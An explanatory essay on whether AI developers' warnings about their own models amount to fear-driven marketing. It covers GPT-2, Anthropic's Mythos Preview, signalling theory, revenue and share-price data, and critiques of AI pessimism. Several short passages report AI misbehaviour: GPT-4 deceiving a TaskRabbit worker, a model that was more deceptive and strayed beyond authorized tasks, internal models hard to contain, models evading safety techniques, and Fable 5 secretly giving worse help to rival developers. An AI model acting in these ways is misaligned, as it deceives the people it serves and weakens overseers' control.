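A warning can make money for a company even if no law follows from it. When Anthropic says its new model can break into widely used software, it also tells banks and software companies that the model is very good. Critics call this fear-driven marketing, in which a company makes, words or times a warning about its own product to raise demand for the product or improve the company's standing.

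### A lie, an exaggeration or a profitable truth

People who call a warning of danger marketing can mean different things. Suppose a developer announces that its new model could shut down a power grid.

The announcement may be a lie, told to get headlines after the engineers tried the model on a copy of a grid's software and failed. It may be an exaggeration, if the model shut down one badly protected substation in a simulation and the company wrote "the grid" in its press release. Or it may be true, and the company may believe it and describe it accurately while knowing that it will bring in customers.

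If a company's warning is a lie, officials should disregard it and perhaps punish the company. If they suspect it is exaggerated, they should ask for the test results. If it is true but profitable, they should treat it as they would a warning from somebody with nothing to sell. Critics who call warnings marketing seldom specify which of these they mean, and some treat a rise in sales as proof of a lie, though it is evidence only of profit. A company may also have mixed motives, such as when it withholds a model because it is dangerous but times the announcement to attract the most attention. In that case, only the timing is marketing.

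In ordinary hype, a seller exaggerates what a product will do for the buyer. In fear-driven marketing, the seller also advertises the product's power but adds that it could hurt people. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" for critics who accept a seller's claims and repeat them with alarm. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", technology that can make people buy almost anything. Critics who warn the public about such technology without asking whether it works help him sell it.

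Hype about AI's dangers can start with a company's own safety report. In 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's tests and failures, described how the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others retold the story widely. Quanta Magazine (2026) pointed out that the card left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, and suggested that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". Harari wasn't selling GPT-4, so his retelling was criti-hype (criticism that amplifies hype) rather than marketing. Whether OpenAI's account was marketing depends on why it left those details out, and the reason could have been careless summarizing. Quanta Magazine also noted that companies publish these cards voluntarily. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, but since January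 2026 California has required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

The dispute about withheld models is older than ChatGPT. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any text a person gave it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would publish a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withhold the full model, its training data and its training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

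The GPT-2 announcement was more cautious than its later reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. OpenAI also mentioned that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, while outside partners studied how people might misuse the model. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, although people had picked the better GPT-2 samples. By then, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of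 International Studies showed that extremists could retrain it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

AI researchers disagreed from the start over whether OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) reported the suspicion that OpenAI wanted media attention, and set out a case for releasing the model. The digital rights group EFF objected to hinting at danger without evidence, whether or not withholding the model was correct. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language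 Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless researchers consider how people will misuse their models.

GPT-2 gives critics a convenient example of a false alarm, and OpenAI has more or less conceded the point. In April 2026 OpenAI called its old fear "a misplaced worry", but said the episode taught it to release models step by step and learn from how people use them. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the release decision in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) highlights his point that a person can correctly predict a development but get its timing wrong. By then, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

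Clark's defense is reasonable, since cheap machine-written spam and fake articles did arrive within a few years. But anyone whose prediction has failed can make the same defense, and a regulator has to know whether this year's model is dangerous. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark all helped write the 2019 announcement. Critics can say that Anthropic's leaders have raised a false alarm before, and defenders can answer that they were worried about misuse two years before they founded the company.

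### The accusations of 2026

In April 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed Mythos in a joint interview on the Core Memory podcast (*The Great Reset At OpenAI*). Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He compared the company to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and then offers to sell people a bomb shelter.

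The bomb shelter comparison is apt in that the seller of the protection also made the danger. But it does not accuse Anthropic of lying about what Mythos Preview can do, because a shelter is worth buying only if the bomb is real. The comparison is also weaker if several companies are building bombs. By May, OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 was among the models that had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's forecast of hacking ability, so banks would have needed better defenses even if Anthropic had built nothing.

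Anthropic also gave away much of the protection at first. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the company offered $100 million in usage credits to the partners in Project Glasswing, its program for repairing important software, and donated $4 million to open-source security. But the credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and a bank that builds its security work around a free model will probably have to pay for the model later.

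Altman's company, OpenAI, competes with Anthropic for customers. In the same month, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and restriction, and that OpenAI's positive message would win. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a caricature. Both remarks appear in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

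The column is mainly about Altman's record. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he likened his work to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Fortune (2025) reported that he agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about AI in the same interview, but also offered a hopeful vision. In April 2026, after a man threw a firebomb at his house, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", but wrote in the same post that fear of AI was justified.

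Critics had accused Altman of using fear long before he accused Anthropic of it. In 2023 an article in The Conversation linked his proposal to license AI developers to large companies' interest in keeping out small ones. The New Republic wrote in April 2026 that he and his competitors either believe fantasies about the end of the world or "think they make for clever marketing". Altman's criticism of Anthropic is inconsistent with his record, but it could still be correct.

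The BBC published a broader attack, *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), a note from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, quotes the linguist Emily Bender's contribution to the article, which describes the warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. "Unsubstantiated" fairly describes many executives' predictions, but it is less fair to the claims about Mythos Preview's hacking ability, which the UK institute partly confirmed. The complaint about distraction doesn't depend on the warnings being false, because even a true warning can take news coverage away from other problems.

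Kherroubi Garcia (2026), writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, thinks executives' talk of danger helps keep regulators away. David Sacks thinks it brings in regulators whom Anthropic can use against its rivals. In June, the government made Anthropic shut off its two newest models, which is hard to fit into Kherroubi Garcia's account and awkward for Sacks's.

### An advertisement with gravestones

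In July Anthropic put some of these fears into an advertisement, which it showed during the World Cup quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes the film, which opens with a burning house. A voice asks whether people can trust AI, over footage of software scanning faces in a crowd. Another asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. About halfway through, the questions change, and the film ends with the slogan "There's hope in hard questions".

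Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) presented the film as part of an effort to learn what the public thinks. The company had already surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users. The company invited people to send in more questions and promised to report publicly on what it did about them. The campaign's website, Anthropic's *There’s hope in hard questions*, includes a question from a substitute teacher who had waited six years for a diagnosis and wanted to know whether AI would make diagnosis faster.

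Altman wrote that he had thought the film was satire. TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* reported mixed reactions overall. Landymore thought Anthropic was making a show of concern to convince people that it was the industry's good guy. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* also described Anthropic as claiming to be the good guy, and said this clashed with how the public sees AI.

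This film fits the definition of fear-driven marketing better than the Mythos announcement does, because Anthropic paid to show it and wanted to improve its own standing. But the film makes no claim about any model, and nobody can test whether a picture of a cemetery is accurate, so it is poor evidence about whether Anthropic lies or exaggerates in its claims.

### What a motive proves

When a speaker has a motive to give a warning, people should put less trust in the speaker's word alone, though the warning may still be true. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and then the developer issues a warning. The more often the developer warns about harmless models, the less the official should raise that estimate.

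| Share of dangerous models the developer warns about | Share of harmless models it warns about | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

The developer in the last row warns about everything, so its warnings contain no information, and the official's estimate should stay at the 20 percent that the other evidence supports. Even a motive strong enough to make a warning worthless doesn't make the warning evidence that the model is safe. A test result matters more than any of these figures. If the official watches the model break into a well-built copy of a bank's network, the company's reason for requesting the meeting hardly matters.

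The same discount applies to the accusers. Altman sells a competing model, and Sacks is a technology investor.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. The further their interests diverge, the less precise the information a sensible listener can take from it.

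A signal that takes effort or money to send can be more convincing, but only if someone who is faking has to spend more to send it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence considered employers who can't see how able an applicant is. A degree can be good evidence of ability even if the student learned nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get one.

Suppose that keeping a harmless model off the market for three months would cost a developer $500 million in sales. Withholding a dangerous model might have a net cost of only $100 million, because the developer would also avoid lawsuits and trouble with the government. If the publicity from withholding a model is worth $200 million, withholding pays only when the model is dangerous, so it is good evidence of danger. If the publicity is worth $600 million, withholding pays whether or not the model is dangerous,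 so it is not evidence of danger.

When a company speaks badly of its own product, the warning is usually more believable because it risks losing sales. An August 2026 article in Fortune pointed out that airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising, and argued that Amodei's constant use of it implies that the whole AI industry is unsafe. If so, his warnings lose Anthropic sales. But unlike the risk of a plane crash, a model's dangerous abilities can attract customers. A bank may well buy a model because it finds flaws that a hacker could use. A warning that a model is powerful therefore also advertises it, and deserves less weight than a warning that it deceives its users, which admits a fault.

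In August, Amodei denied that AI leaders' warnings were the main reason for the public's negative view of AI. He blamed an old distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry, and rejected "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His company had advertised at the World Cup a month earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had also changed his message as both companies prepared to sell shares. If executives believed that fear attracted investors, it would be strange for them to soften their warnings just before selling shares, although they may have been thinking of voters.

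These ideas suggest five tests of a warning:

- Can outsiders check it? A company that publishes its methods or lets others use the model runs the risk that somebody will prove it wrong.
- Did it cost the speaker more than the publicity was worth?
- Do private statements match public ones? Lawsuits against American tobacco companies produced internal documents in which staff accepted that smoking causes cancer, while the companies publicly disputed it. This is the best test for a lie, and usually the hardest to carry out.
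- Did the speaker say the same thing before having anything to sell?
- Do people without a stake agree?

### Four decisions to hold back

Four times, a developer has backed up a warning by withholding or postponing something.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check | Partly | Partly | Barely | Barely |
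| Costly | Not very | Probably | Yes, for a few weeks | Uncertain |
| Private statements match | Unknown | Mostly | No known conflict | No known conflict |
| Older than the commercial interest | Yes | The general worry is | The general worry is | The general worry is |
| People without a stake agree | Divided | Largely, on hacking ability | Unknown | Doubtful that it helps much |

OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, so it can't have withheld GPT-2 to raise sales. But it did need money, and publicity was useful to it. It created a for-profit arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Still, a company trying to frighten people probably wouldn't have published its doubts about its own decision. OpenAI most likely made an honest mistake about timing, and newspapers then sensationalized the story.

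The case of Mythos Preview depends more on how much revenue Anthropic lost by not selling its best model to the public. White House officials doubted that it had the computing power to serve many more customers, and Dresser's memo called its failure to buy enough a "strategic misstep". If Anthropic couldn't have served the public anyway, it lost little by withholding the model. But in April the company said it would wait for better safeguards, and in June it released Fable 5 to the public with strong ones, which counts somewhat against the idea that it withheld Mythos Preview for lack of computing power.

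The company is very unlikely to have lied about the model being dangerous, since National Security Agency staff tested it themselves. A company that knew its product was harmless would be foolish to give it to people who could quickly find that out. Exaggeration is more plausible, since Claude rated many flaws as more serious than the software's maintainers did.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on September 28, looks least like marketing. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. Customers don't want these defects, so admitting to them is poor advertising. But the decision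 may have been ordinary quality control, because a model that strays from its task is a bad product as well as a risky one. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which limited the lost sales. Outsiders still depend on OpenAI's account of its internal tests.

Anthropic's training delay is harder to judge. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller experiments would continue. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

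This estimate measures how much the delay helps the public, but the cost test depends on how much it hurts Anthropic. In the earlier example, each month's delay of a new model postponed about $540 million in sales. At that rate, finishing the model six weeks late would postpone roughly $750 million. If continuing research makes up most of the lost time and the model arrives three days late, the figure is about $54 million, which a company might well spend on an advertising campaign. Outsiders can't see the training schedule, so they can't tell how late the model will be. But Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and investors could sue over a false statement about its plans, which makes the announcement somewhat more credible.

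The draft bill that leaked in October shows the clearest gap between Anthropic's public and private positions. While its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, the company was showing Congress a bill that would have made it hard for the government to block a model. This is a good reason to doubt how much regulation Anthropic wants. It is weaker evidence that the company doesn't believe in the danger, since a company can fear both its own models and government officials.

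### What employees' statements add

The people who build the models know more about them than almost any outsider, and they don't write their companies' press releases. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

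The number of names is impressive, but signing was probably easy for many of them. An Anthropic engineer takes little risk by agreeing with the company's founders. A signature means more from someone whose employer opposes the letter. It is also easier to ask for a slowdown that would bind every competitor than to stop one's own work.

People who leave an AI company give up more than those who warn of danger while working there. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. At 75, he gave up less of a career than a younger researcher would have. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over safety, but he started his own AI company the next month.

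On November 24 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The report is some evidence that the companies' warnings pass the test of private statements, because the staff's fears were at least as strong as anything their employers had announced. But its sources are anonymous and its claims are hard to check. Employees also usually own shares or options in their company, and news of a secret, much stronger model could raise the value of those holdings just before a public offering.

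Equity gives employees reasons to keep quiet as well. Suppose an engineer owns $3 million in shares. If rumors of a powerful model raise the price by 2 percent, she gains $60,000. If the company stops training new models and the price falls by 30 percent, she loses $900,000. Her statement that the internal models are frighteningly capable is therefore weak evidence, but a demand to stop training them is much stronger. According to Axios, some insiders did want training to stop, while others thought the problem could be fixed. This disagreement suggests that they weren't part of a publicity campaign, which would probably have had a consistent message.

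## What alarm does to sales, valuations and rivals

Whether or not a warning is sincere, its effect on a business depends on who hears it and what they do next.

| Audience | How a warning could help the developer | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | They learn that the model is very capable, and may want it more because few have it | They may avoid a risky supplier or object to its safeguards |
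| Security teams and governments | They buy the model to defend themselves | Governments may restrict it or look for another supplier |
| Investors | They see technology that competitors lack | They fear shutdowns, lawsuits and losses that no insurer will cover |
| Researchers | They want to work for a company that seems responsible | They may leave if the company ignores its own warnings |

The costs of alarm are easier to document than the benefits, because banks usually explain why they reject a contract but rarely name a warning as their reason for signing one.

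### The terms of access to Mythos Preview

Once the partners in Project Glasswing had used up their free credits, Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). Having a model read 2 billion tokens of code and write 200 million tokens of analysis would therefore cost $75,000 with Mythos Preview and $30,000 with Fable 5. The higher price may reflect scarcity, or Mythos Preview may have taken more computing power to run.

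On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations, in over 15 countries, to the roughly 50 already in the program (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new members included suppliers of power, water and health care, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. If all 200 organizations spent $5 million a year on the model, Anthropic would take in $1 billion, about 2 percent of its annualized revenue in May. The program could also bring in business indirectly, since Anthropic used the same announcement to promote Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code with Anthropic's public models.

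In October the company replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals. It still offers its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Early access seems to have helped the firms that had it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compared the twelve launch partners and IBM with other firms on how often attackers exploited zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. For firms with access, the probability of such an attack fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models, and by about 60 percent relative to large firms elsewhere. The 13 firms were not a random sample, and with such large security teams they might have improved faster anyway. But if the result holds, partners had a better reason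 to want the model than fear or prestige.

### Revenue before and after the warning

Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $10 billion at the end of 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. It passed $47 billion in May 2026, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI had been valued at $852 billion in March. In August, Anthropic told shareholders that its annualized revenue had reached $65 billion in July, according to Hammond's Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026).

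Most of this growth came shortly before the April warning or after it, so a critic could easily attribute the growth to the warning. The best monthly figures come from Ramp, a payments company that tracks what its American business customers buy. The table draws on Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

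| Period in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic at the end | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 2.8 points |
| February and March | 30.6% | 5.6 points |
| April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | 34.4% | 3.8 points |
| May to August | 43.8% | 2.4 points |

Anthropic gained customers fastest in the two months before the announcement. This doesn't prove that the warning had no effect, because growth might have slowed even more without it. Ramp counts paying businesses regardless of how much they spend, and its customers may not be typical.

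To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know how much Anthropic would have sold if it had said nothing. Demand for AI coding tools was rising at the same time, and Bloomberg, in figures relayed by Kahn, attributes part of Anthropic's growth to it. If that demand alone would have raised the revenue pace to $45 billion by May, the warning could account for at most $2 billion of the $47 billion. If it would have raised the pace only to $35 billion, the warning might account for up to $12 billion, though new models and better salespeople could also explain part of that amount.

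OpenAI is the closest thing to a comparison group because it also sells coding tools. Anthropic gained on OpenAI by an average of 5.9 percentage points a month in February and March, and by 6.7 points in April. The slightly faster gain in April could reflect a benefit from the warning, but one month is too little to establish that, and the two companies were also releasing different products.

Sales of Fable 5 are another reason to doubt that fear sells. The model came from the same line as the one Anthropic had called too dangerous to release, yet more than two months after its launch it accounted for only about 11 percent of businesses' spending on Anthropic's tools, Hammond reported from Ramp's data. Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 had overtaken it within weeks. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called Fable 5 the best-performing model on the market but found that customers did not think the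 extra performance was worth the price, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The publicity may still have helped Anthropic sell its cheaper models.

Competition also limited what Anthropic could gain from scarcity. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but in July it made the model a permanent part of its more expensive plans. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) attributed the change mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol.

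### What the shutdown and the safeguards cost

According to Hammond, the government's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June slowed Anthropic's revenue growth that month, but growth has since recovered. The direct loss was probably modest. At a revenue pace of $65 billion a year, 18 days without a model that brings in 11 percent of sales would cost about $350 million, and less if customers switched to other Claude models.

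The damage to trust may last longer. Kahn reported that the British government began studying how losing access to American models would affect its economy, partly because of the June restrictions. It is also spending £500 million on a fund for AI under national control. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected government to step in once companies built something powerful enough to scare people. He also predicted another shutdown within about six weeks, which did not happen.

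Anthropic's own safeguards also hurt it with customers. With Fable 5, it began keeping users' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days, even for businesses whose earlier agreements said it would keep nothing. It argued that a sophisticated attacker can spread an operation over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then deletes it will miss the pattern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic admitted that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

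Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, agreed that the rule had held back Fable 5. Hammond blames the Trump administration for the rule, but Anthropic says it introduced the rule itself, and it did so three days before the shutdown. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 over the same issue, according to a headline in TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

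At the start of September, Anthropic offered a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Businesses could keep the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems would scan them and send any alarms to the customer's staff. Until this was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no retention. On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that businesses could now store the records themselves. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

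Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an essay on the technology business, makes the best case that Anthropic profits from its safety measures. Records of real use help train better models, so a safety rule that lets Anthropic collect them could also help its business. The essay predicted that Anthropic would start training on the data if customers put up with the rule. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission. It has also since given up custody of much of the data, which would be odd if it wanted the data for training.

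The essay's other example is harder to dismiss. At launch, Fable 5 secretly gave worse help to anyone using it to develop a competing frontier model. Anthropic said it would be dangerous to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After protests, it began openly sending such requests to an older model instead. The company may have believed its reason, but the restriction would also have protected its lead, and customers could not have detected it.

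The essay argues that Anthropic's safety mission also helps it attract researchers, many of them from OpenAI. It says the company sincerely believes in its mission, and that this is more worrying than cynicism because people who are sure of their good intentions can excuse almost anything.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26. About 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages concern risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Anthropic also told investors that:

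- Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing part of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine both.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may make their behavior harder to measure.
- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.
- Its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

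Nolan also lists nationalization among the political risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes another risk for shareholders on its cover. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

These disclosures are weak evidence of fear-driven marketing. Investors can sue over risks that a company hides, so its lawyers have a strong reason to list even remote ones. Critics of the filing complained that it contained too little alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it contained little about the risks to people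 other than investors.

Investors have little reason to mark down Anthropic for the risk of extinction, since such a disaster would also ruin their other investments. A shutdown or a lost contract would hurt Anthropic alone, but the doubts investors raised in 2026 were more often about the price of AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described one company that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and quoted a chief executive who called customers' switching to cheaper models an "existential" risk for AI companies. In August, two months after the shutdown, investors still expected the offering to value Anthropic at $2 trillion or more, Hammond reported. That is about 31 times its annualized revenue, up from about 21 times in May.

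### What share prices can show

Economists often measure the effect of an announcement with an event study. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that from what the share did around the announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share responds to market moves. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 1 percent, the share should gain 1.2 percent. If it gains 6.2 percent instead, the abnormal return is 5 percent. Researchers then check whether 5 percent is unusual for that share. They prefer to average over many announcements, because other news on the same day could explain a single jump.

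Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly in April, so the nearest evidence of how alarm affects valuations comes from security companies. In late March, Fortune reported on Mythos after Anthropic accidentally left draft documents publicly accessible. CrowdStrike's shares fell 7 percent in a day and Palo Alto Networks' fell 6 percent, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*, though Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* put both falls at 5 percent. When Anthropic named the two companies as launch partners in April, CrowdStrike rose 6.2 percent and Palo Alto Networks nearly 5 percent. That Thursday, security and software shares dropped sharply again as investors worried that AI would disrupt the companies' business, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

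These figures are raw price changes, not adjusted for market movements. They suggest that investors took the model's abilities seriously and briefly saw a partnership with Anthropic as valuable. They can't show whether the warning was accurate, since investors had little more information than anyone else, and they don't measure Anthropic's own gains.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), an event study of 29 frontier model releases, found that the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed around the release dates. The releases include Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 2.0, which came without comparable warnings of danger. Investors therefore seem to reward progress in AI with or without a warning.

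*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at news about Anthropic from early 2026, before the Mythos announcement. Around one event in February, the shares that fell most belonged to service companies whose work AI threatened to replace. Trading volume was about double the expected level for both those shares and the control group, so the news may not have caused the extra trading. The study presents its results as exploratory.

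### How competitors positioned themselves

OpenAI attacked Anthropic's warnings in April and later issued similar ones. By mid-August it had announced that its own unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's safety framework, Kahn reported. That month it also introduced a customer data policy similar to the one Anthropic announced in September, according to The Stack. A rival that thought such restrictions were just for show could have won customers by refusing to adopt them.

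OpenAI instead competed on price and access, releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone in July at a much lower price than Fable 5's. By late August, its annualized revenue had risen 35 percent in the quarter to more than $40 billion, according to Hammond. Developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, offered even cheaper models.

Microsoft, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Claude, encouraged customers to depend less on any one model. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies in an essay quoted by Stratechery to build AI systems that keep what they learn when the underlying model changes. He warned that the public would not tolerate a few models taking all the value in every industry. His message helps Microsoft's business, because the company sells the software and cloud services that customers would use to build such systems.

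## The critique of AI pessimism

The critique of AI pessimism concerns a warning's effects, whereas the charge of marketing concerns the speaker's motives. Critics of pessimism argue that talk of catastrophe discourages people from using AI, investing in it and supporting it, and that this does harm even if the speaker is sincere. Suppose an engineer finds a small crack in a toll bridge and describes it on the evening news. Drivers avoid the bridge, and the town loses the toll money it needed for the repair. The engineer was honest, and right about the crack, but the town might have been better off if she had told the mayor privately.

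### Huang, Sacks and Baker

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on the No Priors podcast in January 2026 that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with an "end of the world narrative", TechSpot reported. He conceded that it would be too simplistic to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists. But he thought that "90% of the messaging" was about doom, and that it scared people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He gave no source for the 90% figure.

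By July he was blunter. In an interview reported in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he called predictions that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense" and said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger.

*America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, called the "doomer" mindset a "self-inflicted injury" at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. He feared that the West would suffer a "fit of pessimism" and worried that "we could lose the AI race" if the states had 1,200 different AI laws.

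In August, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Dario Amodei for feeding public hostility to AI and opposition to data centers, and feared that America would lose its lead as a result, Kahn reported. Baker wrote that Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation and should become "a more positive advocate for his own industry", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*.

Huang's July remarks combine the pessimism critique with two other charges, that the warnings are false and that some companies use them to get favorable rules. Baker's argument doesn't depend on either charge. If the warnings don't produce the rules Amodei wants, they do harm and no good, however sincere he is. Amodei replied that he had not lost, since he was "very supportive" of the testing that the Trump administration was reportedly planning. The White House accord, signed six weeks later, gives his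 reply a little more support.

The three men's combined argument is that warnings make the public hostile, this hostility leads to bad laws and blocked data centers, these slow adoption and investment, and the United States then falls behind China. Each step could be true without leading to the next.

### Do warnings turn people against AI?

Americans have grown more hostile to at least part of the industry. In early August, 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March, according to University of Pennsylvania surveys reported in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). In a Gallup survey described by Fortune, nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up sharply from the year before.

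The timing fits Baker's claim. Between the two Pennsylvania surveys, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the government shut down two models, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But data centers and electricity bills were also in the news that summer. Even if the warnings caused the entire increase, 49 percent of Americans had opposed a local data center before it.

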